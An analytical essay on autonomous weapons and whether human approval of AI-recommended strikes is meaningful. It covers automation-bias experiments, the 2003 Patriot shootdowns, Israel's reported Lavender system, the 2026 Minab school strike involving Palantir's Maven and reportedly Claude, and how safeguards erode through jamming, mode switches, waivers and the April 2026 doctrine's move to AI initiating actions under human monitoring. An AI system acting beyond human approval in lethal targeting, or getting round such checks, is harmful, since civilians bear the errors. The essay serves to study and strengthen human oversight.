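British policy is close to the American one. Ministers said in 2022 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. But they also said that human involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Under the second option, a drone could choose its own targets within a preset area. A 2026 article on 72news.ru, *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, mentioned a *Financial Times* report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. The mention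 is a single line in a Russian outlet and doesn't specify which weapons or human checks would apply, so it is not good evidence that the policy has changed.

France seems stricter because it rejects a whole class of weapons, though few armies would want them. Its defence ethics committee defined the class in 2021, when it opposed weapons that could operate outside the chain of command and change their own rules without human approval. A drone that searches a fixed area for tanks, using rules its commander set, might count as a weapon with some autonomy, which France allows under certain conditions.

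China's definition is narrower still. In a 2018 paper for the CCW talks, it defined these weapons by five features: they are lethal, act without any human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, attack indiscriminately, and learn on their own in ways that exceed human expectations. A drone that hunted people but could not learn during its flight would lack one of the five. China also supported a ban only on using these weapons, which would allow it to go on developing them.

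Russia has opposed new binding rules and argued at the CCW that each state should choose its own form of human control. On that view, engineers who set a V2U's search area and target types before launch could count as controlling it, even if it has no modem and nobody can recall it.

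## What a person's approval adds

Many of the promises governments have made depend on a person approving or supervising attacks. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough.

Approval prevents mistakes only if the approver sometimes refuses, and refuses wrong attacks more often than right ones. In the earlier example of a town, software flagged 293 people, of whom 95 were lawful targets. If an approver rejected 90 per cent of the wrong flags and none of the right ones, 115 attacks would go ahead, 83 per cent of them on lawful targets. If the approver rejected only 30 per cent of the wrong flags, that share would be 41 per cent. If the approver accepted every flag, it would be 32 per cent, the same as with no approver.

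### What an approver needs

The Cove describes an officer who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 am, with a confidence score of 0.94. An allied intelligence team that the officer has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's movements. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has 30 seconds to give advice.

The officer really makes the decision only if there is time to examine the evidence, and 90 seconds is very little for reviewing 16 hours of work. The officer also needs information from outside the software, such as a scout's report or a second camera. Someone who sees only the model's picture and score can judge whether the recommendation looks plausible, but cannot check whether it is correct.

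Approvers also have to understand how the software fails. For example, someone who takes a score of 0.94 as a 94 per cent chance that the software is right may refuse too rarely. Finally, approvers must be free to refuse. If superiors question every refusal but never an approval, officers will soon learn to approve.

### How many requests one person can judge

Suppose 100 drones each ask for one decision a minute, and a careful decision takes 20 seconds. The drones create 2,000 seconds of work every minute, and each operator can do 60 seconds of it:

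operators needed = (100 × 20) / 60 ≈ 33

A single operator would have 0.6 seconds per request, which is barely enough time to press a button.

Even 33 operators would be too few in practice, because they would have no spare time and requests come in bursts. If requests reach one operator at random, and some decisions take much longer than others, the average time in minutes from request to answer is

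T = 1 / (m − r)

where m is the number of decisions the operator can make in a minute and r is the number of requests that arrive. An operator who can make three decisions a minute and receives two requests takes a minute on average to answer each one. At 2.7 requests a minute, the average rises to 3 minutes 20 seconds, and a man on foot could be almost 300 metres away by then. To keep its operators busy only two-thirds of the time, the unit would need 50 of them.

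Few armies would assign 50 people to approve targets for 100 drones. They could reduce the work by letting an operator approve targets in batches, or by letting the drones attack unless the operator objects. This is how each arrangement would work with one operator and 100 requests a minute:

| Arrangement | What the operator can do in a minute | If the operator is distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each attack | Judge 3 requests carefully while 97 wait | The drones do not attack |
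| Approving a batch | Approve all 100 after an average of 0.6 seconds on each | The drones attack every target on the list, including the wrong ones |
| Supervising with a veto | Check 3 attacks carefully while 97 go ahead unchecked | The drones attack |

Approving 20 targets at once is reasonable when they are bombers parked on a runway, because they look alike and are unlikely to move before the attack. It is much riskier when the targets are people in a town, because each may be doing something different and a child may walk up to any of them after the operator approves the list.

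A veto is most useful when waiting is more dangerous than firing, such as when missiles are approaching a ship. To use it, the operator has to notice a mistake, understand it and react before impact. In DARPA's flight tests, safety pilots watching a single drone sometimes failed to do this.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. People may follow wrong advice, or they may miss a problem because the machine did not warn them about it.

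Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both errors in a 1999 experiment with 80 students on a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid noticed 97 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

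A 2024 study in *Scientific Reports* by Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, simulated decisions to fire. Participants briefly saw aerial pictures marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer and decide whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their answer, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 per cent. Changing their answer was partly reasonable, since their memory was uncertain and they did not know that the advice was random. But an operator often has just as little basis for judging the advice.

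In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants made an identification and could later change their answer. In between, all but a control group saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an algorithm, with varying amounts of testing and training behind it. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

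If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make them worse approvers than no course would. Horowitz and Kahn chose members of the public partly because experts' earlier training might have influenced the results. This choice makes it easier to compare countries, but the results may not apply to trained crews.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Trained crews made similar mistakes during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can fire automatically or wait for its crew's approval. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

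The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for an anti-radar missile were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The crew's training had focused on reacting quickly to threats rather than recognising false alarms. The battery was also missing some communications equipment, so the crew knew little about the wider air traffic. They had a minute to decide, three times as long as the careful decision in the swarm example, but almost no information to check the software against.

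On 2 April 2003, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In Paul Scharre's account, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready without realising that the system was in automatic mode, and the system fired. If so, the officer thought a person still had to decide whether to fire, when the system could already fire without approval.

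The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of false alarms could be deadly. The same could be true of a drone looking for a few fighters in a town.

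### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Israel's army had used an AI system called Lavender to list suspected members of armed groups in Gaza. Their sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the system had marked up to 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

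According to The Cove, the army acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for comparing intelligence sources. The army said such systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and called the reported figures "baseless in fact".

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. At 20 minutes each, the review would take more than 12,000 hours. But checking only that the target is a man would not catch any of the men the system had listed by mistake.

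The Cove argues that an army using AI recommendations on this scale needs a clear approval procedure, whichever side is right about the figures. That is true, but the figures still matter, and the most useful one would be how often officers rejected a name. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong and officers rejected 1 per cent, they must have missed most of the errors. The six officers' accounts are serious evidence that some approvals were superficial, but they can't show how common this was across the army.

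Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because people approved the targets and carried out the attacks. Their approval was therefore the main protection against its mistakes.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation who were cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump has said he does not think American forces did it.

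The building had once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence separated it from the base by 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but the system containing the note was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the building as a Guard facility.

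NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the even older 2018 image. The officials may have had a poorer image, or one in which nobody had labelled the building as a school.

The outdated entry went into the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines data from more than 150 sources. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven also matched targets with the units best placed to strike them and suggested how to carry out the attacks. Its recommended targets for the first day included the school.

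The investigators blamed AI mainly for encouraging too much trust. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information, though it is unclear why. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, in a campaign that hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

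The public accounts do not show whether an AI model ranked the school as a target or whether Maven only passed on the database entry. They also do not show how long anyone spent reviewing it. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had played a part.

Reports differ on how much Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, contributed to choosing targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude worked inside Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the targets. Both could be right, because Claude might have processed an entry that was already wrong. Neither account establishes whether Claude handled the entry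 for the school.

The Pentagon's own report might answer some of these questions, but it does not appear to have come out. In October, officials planned to withhold it until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

On the available evidence, the error that led to the attack on a school began when people failed to update a database, so it is too strong to claim that AI chose to attack the school. But AI seems to have made the error harder to catch by speeding up the work and giving staff false confidence in the data.

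Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews traditionally all help check a target. If six reviewers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing a mistake, the chance that all six missed it would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If all six relied on the same database entry, that chance could be close to 50 per cent, because they would in effect be making a single check.

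No civilian-harm team reviewed the site, though one might have provided an independent check by mapping who used the buildings around the base. Hegseth had cut staff in these teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the target. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, told the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*, 2026) that the cuts had also stopped work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other places that US forces must not attack.

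In September, UN-appointed investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* describes the alleged crime as launching an indiscriminate attack. The investigators also concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, a failure that "went beyond negligence".

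### How many people died in Minab

Published death tolls range from 108 to at least 175, largely because they come from different stages of the count. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's breakdown. Airwars, a London group that records civilian deaths in war, identified victims by name.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Children | Basis |
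|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, first day | At least 108 | Not given | Bodies received; the doctors expected the total to rise |
| Iranian state media, following days | About 150, then 168 | Not given | No public list of names |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer, 11 March | At least 175 | "Scores" | No breakdown |
| Minab prosecutor, early April | 156 | 120 pupils | Breakdown by group, including an unborn child |
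| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 aged 13 or under | 157 names |

The two most detailed counts are very close. Excluding the unborn child, the prosecutor's total is 155 (120 pupils and 35 adults). Airwars names 123 children and 34 adults. The three extra children may not have been pupils at the school, though neither count confirms this.

In March, Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* also used the figure of 168 deaths. Early counts were difficult because the explosions had left many bodies unrecognisable and Iran had shut down the internet. The best-supported estimate is Airwars' range of 157 to 168 deaths, including at least 123 children.

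### Mistakes people make without AI

People also make targeting mistakes without AI. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger officer describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that enemy fighters were approaching, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded.

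Ramos used his own judgment and several sources of information, and he still got it wrong. He thinks AI that pointed out contradictions between his sources might have helped. But he opposes letting AI decide in close combat on the ground, because it cannot judge people's intentions in such confusing surroundings. His experience supports the first view more than the second, because it doesn't show that people make fewer of these mistakes than a machine would.

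More time to decide doesn't always prevent mistakes. In August 2021 American forces watched a man's car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed him and nine other civilians. They had mistaken him for a terrorist, and his ordinary errands seemed to confirm it.

In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer had correctly recorded it climbing. An approver who trusted the computer's data more would have been less likely to fire.

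These cases are a good argument against treating human approval as a guarantee, but they don't justify removing it. A person and a machine can each catch some of the other's mistakes if they use different information. The moral case against letting machines decide to kill also does not depend on whether people or machines make fewer errors.

### Measures that improve approval

Showing operators how uncertain the software is can help them. In a 2006 study by John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter, 30 pilots flew a simulated aircraft with an aid that diagnosed icing. Pilots who saw continuous updates of the aid's confidence stalled less often and were more likely to change their response when its first advice was wrong. But in a 2020 study by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy, confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI system but did not make their final decisions more accurate.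 Military software will also sometimes report high confidence when it is wrong, especially in places it was not trained for.

Another method is to make approvers think before they accept a recommendation, for example by having them give their own answer first. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several such designs in 2021 on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than explaining its recommendations did, but did not eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least, so operators might try to get round them.

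In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training that warned people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing problems the aid had missed. Two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. In another of their studies, people who expected to have to justify their accuracy made fewer errors of both kinds.

The Cove proposes five procedures for military units:

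- The operator reads out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of its data, and the commander acknowledges each before approving.
- Staff flag recommendations from models with doubtful training data or a recent update.
- A second person must approve the riskiest strikes.
- The legal adviser asks five set questions, including whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.
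- The unit reviews AI-recommended strikes afterwards and keeps a record of the model and the checks.

None of these has measured results yet. The question about independent evidence is probably the most valuable, because it addresses the weakness in both the Tornado and Minab cases. The second approver looks less promising, given the experiments with two-person crews, unless that person has separate information.

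After Minab, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the tool had already caught some anomalies. It could prevent a similar mistake, but staff may also rely even more on Maven to catch bad data and check less themselves.

Armies could test their approvers by putting deliberately wrong recommendations into exercises and counting how many the approvers reject. The tests would also show whether 20 seconds is enough for a careful decision. If a decision took 40 seconds, the 100 drones would need 67 operators instead of 33.

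## How commitments to human decisions erode

If careful approval for 100 drones takes 67 operators, an army can save a lot of money by requiring approval less often. Most pressures on human control similarly start with a practical problem that makes the human decision slow, expensive or impossible. Someone allows an exception, and it becomes routine, though the official wording may stay the same.

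### Jamming

Terminal guidance overcomes jamming only if the pilot has already picked a target. If the link fails earlier, the drone must either abort the attack or select a target itself.

Early failures become more common as jammers reach further. Suppose a unit needs ten attacks, and a share j of its drones lose contact before the pilot has found a target. If those drones always give up, the unit has to launch on average

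drones needed = 10 / (1 − j)

To get ten attacks, a commander must launch about 11 drones if a tenth lose contact, 20 if half do and 50 if four-fifths do. A commander who has to launch 50 will wonder why the 40 that lost contact could not have found targets by themselves.

Drones in Ukraine first gained terminal guidance, and Russia has since probably launched V2U drones that nobody could contact in flight. That order fits the mechanism, though Russia may have had other reasons to leave out the modem, such as cost. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, also had terminal guidance. They could pursue a chosen target after losing their link to the operator, but operators still flew them until the final dive.

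Fibre-optic cables help counter this pressure by keeping the pilot connected. A US rule also helps by requiring a weapon to stop or request new instructions if it cannot attack as its commander intended. Low prices limit the loss when drones abort their attacks. At about £300 for a simple attack drone, the 40 that aborted cost about £12,000 and some may be recoverable, but the crews who launched them are harder to replace.

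### Attacks too fast for a person

A missile flying at 300 metres a second and detected 10 kilometres away arrives in 33 seconds. If a careful decision takes 20 seconds, a ship's crew can judge one missile in that time but not five. Navies have therefore let guns such as the Phalanx fire by themselves since the 1980s, a practice that is hard to object to.

Speed is a much stronger argument for automating defensive weapons than for automating a target list, because an attacking army usually has more control over its pace than a defending one. In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", NDTV reports. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, though no incoming missiles forced them to move that fast. Some of those targets may have been about to move, but a building such as the school in Minab was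 not.

When one side automates to gain time, it also leaves the other with less time to respond and a stronger reason to automate. Both may end up with faster weapons and no more time to decide than before.

The best protection is to allow automatic fire only where a human really wouldn't have time to decide. The Pentagon takes roughly this approach by exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review.

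### More weapons than operators

A government can buy drones faster than it can train people to judge targets. The Trump administration asked Congress for $53.6 billion to expand drone production, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Senate appropriators included $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them in their spending bill. The two figures cover different things, and neither shows how many armed drones the Pentagon will get.

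Human control depends on how many drones need a firing decision at once, not on how many an army owns. An army could let hundreds of drones search while limiting attacks to the number its operators can judge. Ten operators who each need 20 seconds per decision can make 30 decisions a minute, so the swarm could attack at most 30 targets a minute. This limit would be easy to keep in an exercise, but a commander whose troops were under fire would be tempted to lift it.

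More trained people would also help. Vincent reports that Pentagon officials, in a memo of 30 November, set a deadline of 4 December for directing the armed services on career fields in robotics. It is unclear whether people in those careers will judge targets or mainly fly and repair the machines.

### Approval that is only a setting

Some drones, such as Anduril's Altius, seem to be semi-autonomous only because their owners run them that way. Making an older weapon work without an operator would have required new hardware, funding and years of testing. With a drone like this, someone may only have to change a setting, perhaps during a battle and under pressure from the unit that wants the attack.

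A crew may also not know which mode is on, as apparently happened when a Patriot shot down an American jet in 2003. There is no public evidence that a US unit has deliberately switched a semi-autonomous drone to a mode in which it chooses its own targets. The "Terminator mode" that a Ukrainian drone maker described would involve such a switch, if his account is true.

On paper, the US directive deals with this well, because leaving an autonomous mode switched off does not exempt a weapon from senior review. But the rule depends on someone noticing when an update adds such a mode.

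Good records would make a secret switch riskier. A draft law that a US Senate committee approved in June would require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection and to give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The records would help only if they survived the attack, and a drone that destroys itself could destroy them too.

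### From one target to an area

A promise that "a person selects the target" can stay true while the person decides less and less:

| What the person selects | What the person has judged | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| One lorry in the camera image | That lorry, at that moment | How to reach it |
| Ten tanks in a formation | Those tanks, when someone last saw them | Which to attack first |
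| Any tank in a valley | The place and the type | Which tanks to attack |
| Any hostile soldier in a district | The place and a description | Who counts as hostile |

Only the first two rows fit the US definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon has not said how narrowly an operator must define a group. An officer under pressure can therefore widen the definition gradually, from tanks in a formation to tanks that probably belonged to it, and then to tanks nearby.

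Planning software could further widen what a single human approval covers. The American company Scale AI uses the term "agentic warfare" for software that would plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. A commander who approved such a plan might be approving attacks on targets that the software had not yet found. The commander would have decided to go ahead with the operation without deciding whether to attack any particular person it killed.

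Commitments to human decisions are harder to erode when each approval has precise limits on time and place, because an operator then has to look again once the situation has changed. For swarms, the most useful rule would be that an approval expires after a few minutes unless someone has kept the targets in view.

### Waivers and faster routes

A waiver lets an official skip a rule without changing it. The US deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent need. The unit that requests a waiver gets its weapon sooner, while much of the risk falls on people near the target, who have no part in the decision. Such requests are hard to refuse in a war, when almost every need is urgent. It is not publicly known whether anyone has used this waiver.

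In a civilian parallel, the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power in 2026 to waive any requirement of its AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and cannot waive legal requirements, but a prohibition that one official can lift is closer to a requirement to get that official's approval.

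Weapons programmes can also avoid checks without a waiver. The Pentagon has a purchasing route, called the middle tier, for prototypes and equipment that it wants quickly. Officials in its weapons-testing office worry that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests under combat conditions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 middle-tier projects. This shows how a temporary shortcut can become a normal way of buying weapons, though it doesn't prove that anyone chose the route to avoid testing.

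Expiry dates and public reporting would make waivers safer. The waiver for autonomous weapons has no time limit, but President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security sets one for a different waiver. According to Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026), the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy, and any waiver of that order lasts at most a year and must be reported to White House officials.

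### Fear that a rival will go first

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to keep human approval for attacks on people. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state:

| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A drops approval** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If state B keeps human approval, state A gets 5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If B drops approval, A gets 1 by dropping it too and nothing by keeping it. A therefore does better by dropping approval whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both drop it and end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and restraint is not stable if the states choose only once.

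Restraint can last if the states face the choice repeatedly and each threatens to drop approval for good once it catches the other cheating. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much a state values the next round compared with the present one, and let q be the chance of catching a cheat in each round. A state that keeps approval forever gets 3 / (1 − δ) in total. The value of cheating, V, is 5 now plus whatever follows:

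V = 5 + δ[q / (1 − δ) + (1 − q)V]

The first term in the brackets is what the cheat gets after being caught, when both states receive 1 in every round. The second is what it gets by escaping notice and cheating again. Keeping approval is worth at least as much as cheating when

δ ≥ 1 / (1 + q)

If each state always catches the other, δ has to be at least 0.5 for restraint to hold. If the chance of catching the other is one in ten, δ has to be about 0.91, so both states must care almost as much about the future as about the present. If they never catch each other, restraint fails for any δ below 1.

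Autonomous weapons are probably near the bad end of this range, because inspectors can rarely tell from a wreck whether a person chose the target. War makes commitments even harder to sustain, since a government that fears defeat next month has little reason to value later rounds.

The history of poison gas fits this reasoning. In the Second World War, Germany, Britain and the United States all had large stocks but did not use them against one another on the battlefield. Each could expect its enemy to detect a gas attack quickly and retaliate in kind. Japan did use gas in China, which could not retaliate in the same way.

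The payoff of 5 may also be too high. Autonomous weapons that often hit the wrong people, endanger their own side's troops or alienate allies might be worth only 2 to a state that adopted them alone. A would then prefer to keep approval if B kept it, since 3 is more than 2, but would still drop it if B dropped it. If A thinks B will keep approval with probability p, keeping it is worth 3p to A and dropping it is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Keeping approval is therefore better for A if p is more than a half.

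In this second game, false rumours can be enough to end restraint that both sides wanted to keep. A manufacturer that exaggerates what its drones can do therefore does some harm even if the drones never work as advertised. This game seems to better describe attacks on people in towns, where recognition errors are common. The prisoner's dilemma is more plausible at a heavily jammed front, where an army may gain much more by dropping human approval of strikes.

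The April doctrine already cites adversaries' progress in AI as one reason US forces may need full autonomy. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch took the opposite view in Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*, arguing that smaller states can create norms that major powers eventually follow, as with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Norms can discourage states from going first, but the landmine example now also supports the argument about rivals. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, which never joined it.

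### The submarine rules of the 1930s

The United States has abandoned a public restraint on a weapon before. Under the traditional rules of naval war, a warship could normally sink an enemy merchant ship only after stopping it and moving everyone aboard to a place of safety. German submarines broke these rules in the First World War. One of them sank the liner *Lusitania* in May 1915, killing almost 1,200 people, including 128 Americans. Germany's return to unrestricted attacks in February 1917 helped bring the United States into the war two months later.

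American diplomats then pressed for limits on submarines. A treaty of 1922 never took effect because France did not ratify it. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which the United States ratified, applied the traditional rules to submarines. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea was calm enough and land or another ship was near. Most of the treaty expired in 1936, but a protocol kept the submarine rules in force with no end date. More than 40 states had accepted them by 1939, including Germany and Japan.

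The rules took away most of a submarine's advantage. To stop a ship, the submarine had to surface, where a single shell from an armed merchant ship could cripple it. The submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and the ship it had stopped could radio for help during the search.

The naval historian Joel Ira Holwitt traces the American decision to wage unrestricted submarine warfare in *"Execute against Japan"* (2009). The Navy's instructions of May 1941 still contained the treaty rules, but officers were already discussing war zones where submarines could attack without warning. In late November Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the Navy, told the commander of the US fleet in the Philippines to expect permission for unrestricted attacks if war came. On 7 December, about four and a half hours after the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, Stark gave the order: "Execute against Japan unrestricted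 air and submarine warfare."

American submarines went on to sink more than 1,100 Japanese merchant ships, which helped cut Japan off from oil and food. The rules formally stayed in force. The Nuremberg judges found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them, but did not base his sentence on those breaches. One reason was that Admiral Chester Nimitz had confirmed that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

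Several of the pressures on human control were present in 1941. The rules made submarines far less useful, and planners had prepared an exception without changing the public text. Germany was already sinking ships without warning in the Atlantic. Japan had not waged a similar campaign against American shipping, and its navy intended its submarines mainly for attacking warships, so the United States had relatively little reason to fear retaliation.

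The comparison fails in four ways, and they do not all point in the same direction:

- Stark changed which ships submarines could attack, not who chose them. An officer still selected every target, so the case is evidence about how long restraints last in war rather than about human control itself.
- Obeying the submarine rules meant giving up surprise. Letting a person choose the target usually costs a drone much less, as terminal guidance shows, so this restraint should be easier to keep.
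- Survivors and missing ships soon revealed unrestricted submarine warfare. A change in a drone's settings may never become public.
- The United States broke a treaty in 1941. It has no treaty to break on autonomous weapons, and its own policy already allows them with senior approval.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised version of the US military's targeting doctrine, which sets out how its forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the revision, and the document is unclassified but not public. Bloomberg News reviewed it, and NDTV carries Bloomberg's account. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would put people on the loop rather than in it. The chapter also raises the possibility of "completely autonomous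 systems", citing the speed of future wars and rivals' progress.

The chapter describes what may happen and does not authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. The pending update of the weapons directive could provide them.

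A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which assists the most senior US officers, said the revision drew on exercises, wargames and a forecast of future threats. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. As reported, neither disputed the passages about AI initiating actions. The Pentagon's assurance can be accurate today even if the chapter is right about the future. But a military that expects to move people from approving actions to monitoring them is likely to buy equipment and train crews for that change.

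### The Autonomous Warfare Command

In April 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress he planned a "sub-unified command", part of a larger command, for autonomous warfare. By 30 September the plan had become a separate command under a four-star general or admiral. The United States has 11 such commands and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

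Hegseth argued that war was changing faster than the Pentagon could buy equipment. He wants to bring soldiers, engineers and companies together and move funding decisions closer to front-line units. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that the units will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who are setting up the autonomous warfare command, wrote in October that the Pentagon would use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*.

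Combat tests drones realistically and provides better evidence than a sales presentation. But picking the wrong target, which teaches engineers something in an exercise, may kill someone in combat. Measures such as targets destroyed or cost per hit would also favour a fast drone over one that waits for approval, unless evaluators count wrong attacks as well.

The US directive does not count tests as fielding, so an official might also try to postpone the second senior review by calling an autonomous weapon's first use in combat a test. That reading of the directive would defeat the purpose of the review, and no public evidence suggests that anyone has proposed it.

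The November memo calls for officials to discuss the command's powers with Congress by the end of December and to send Trump their choice of commander by 7 January. Such a command needs a law, but according to Vincent, West and Strasiser wrote that without one the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Congress may well agree to the plan, since the Senate committee's draft law also calls for a robotics command. The memo's mission statement is about building drones quickly and cheaply and "winning the cost exchange". It does not mention human judgment, but a mission statement is short, and the directive would apply to the command anyway.

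### Cuts to testing and civilian-harm offices

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee how the services test weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cites as his reason an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons.

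The office has gone from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Its oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post rose from about 2 to almost 6. This comparison is rough, because it leaves out military staff and not every post involves assessing weapons. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes but found that they reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff said they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know well, which made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults.

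The public can also see less of the office's work. By 31 July 2026 its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Critics of the cuts wrote the letter, but its staffing figures come from the GAO.

These changes weaken a safeguard because the US directive depends on realistic tests, though they are not specific to autonomous weapons and nobody has shown that they let an unsafe one through. The Senate committee's draft would also require this office to check that autonomous weapons work against enemies who adapt. Yet the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

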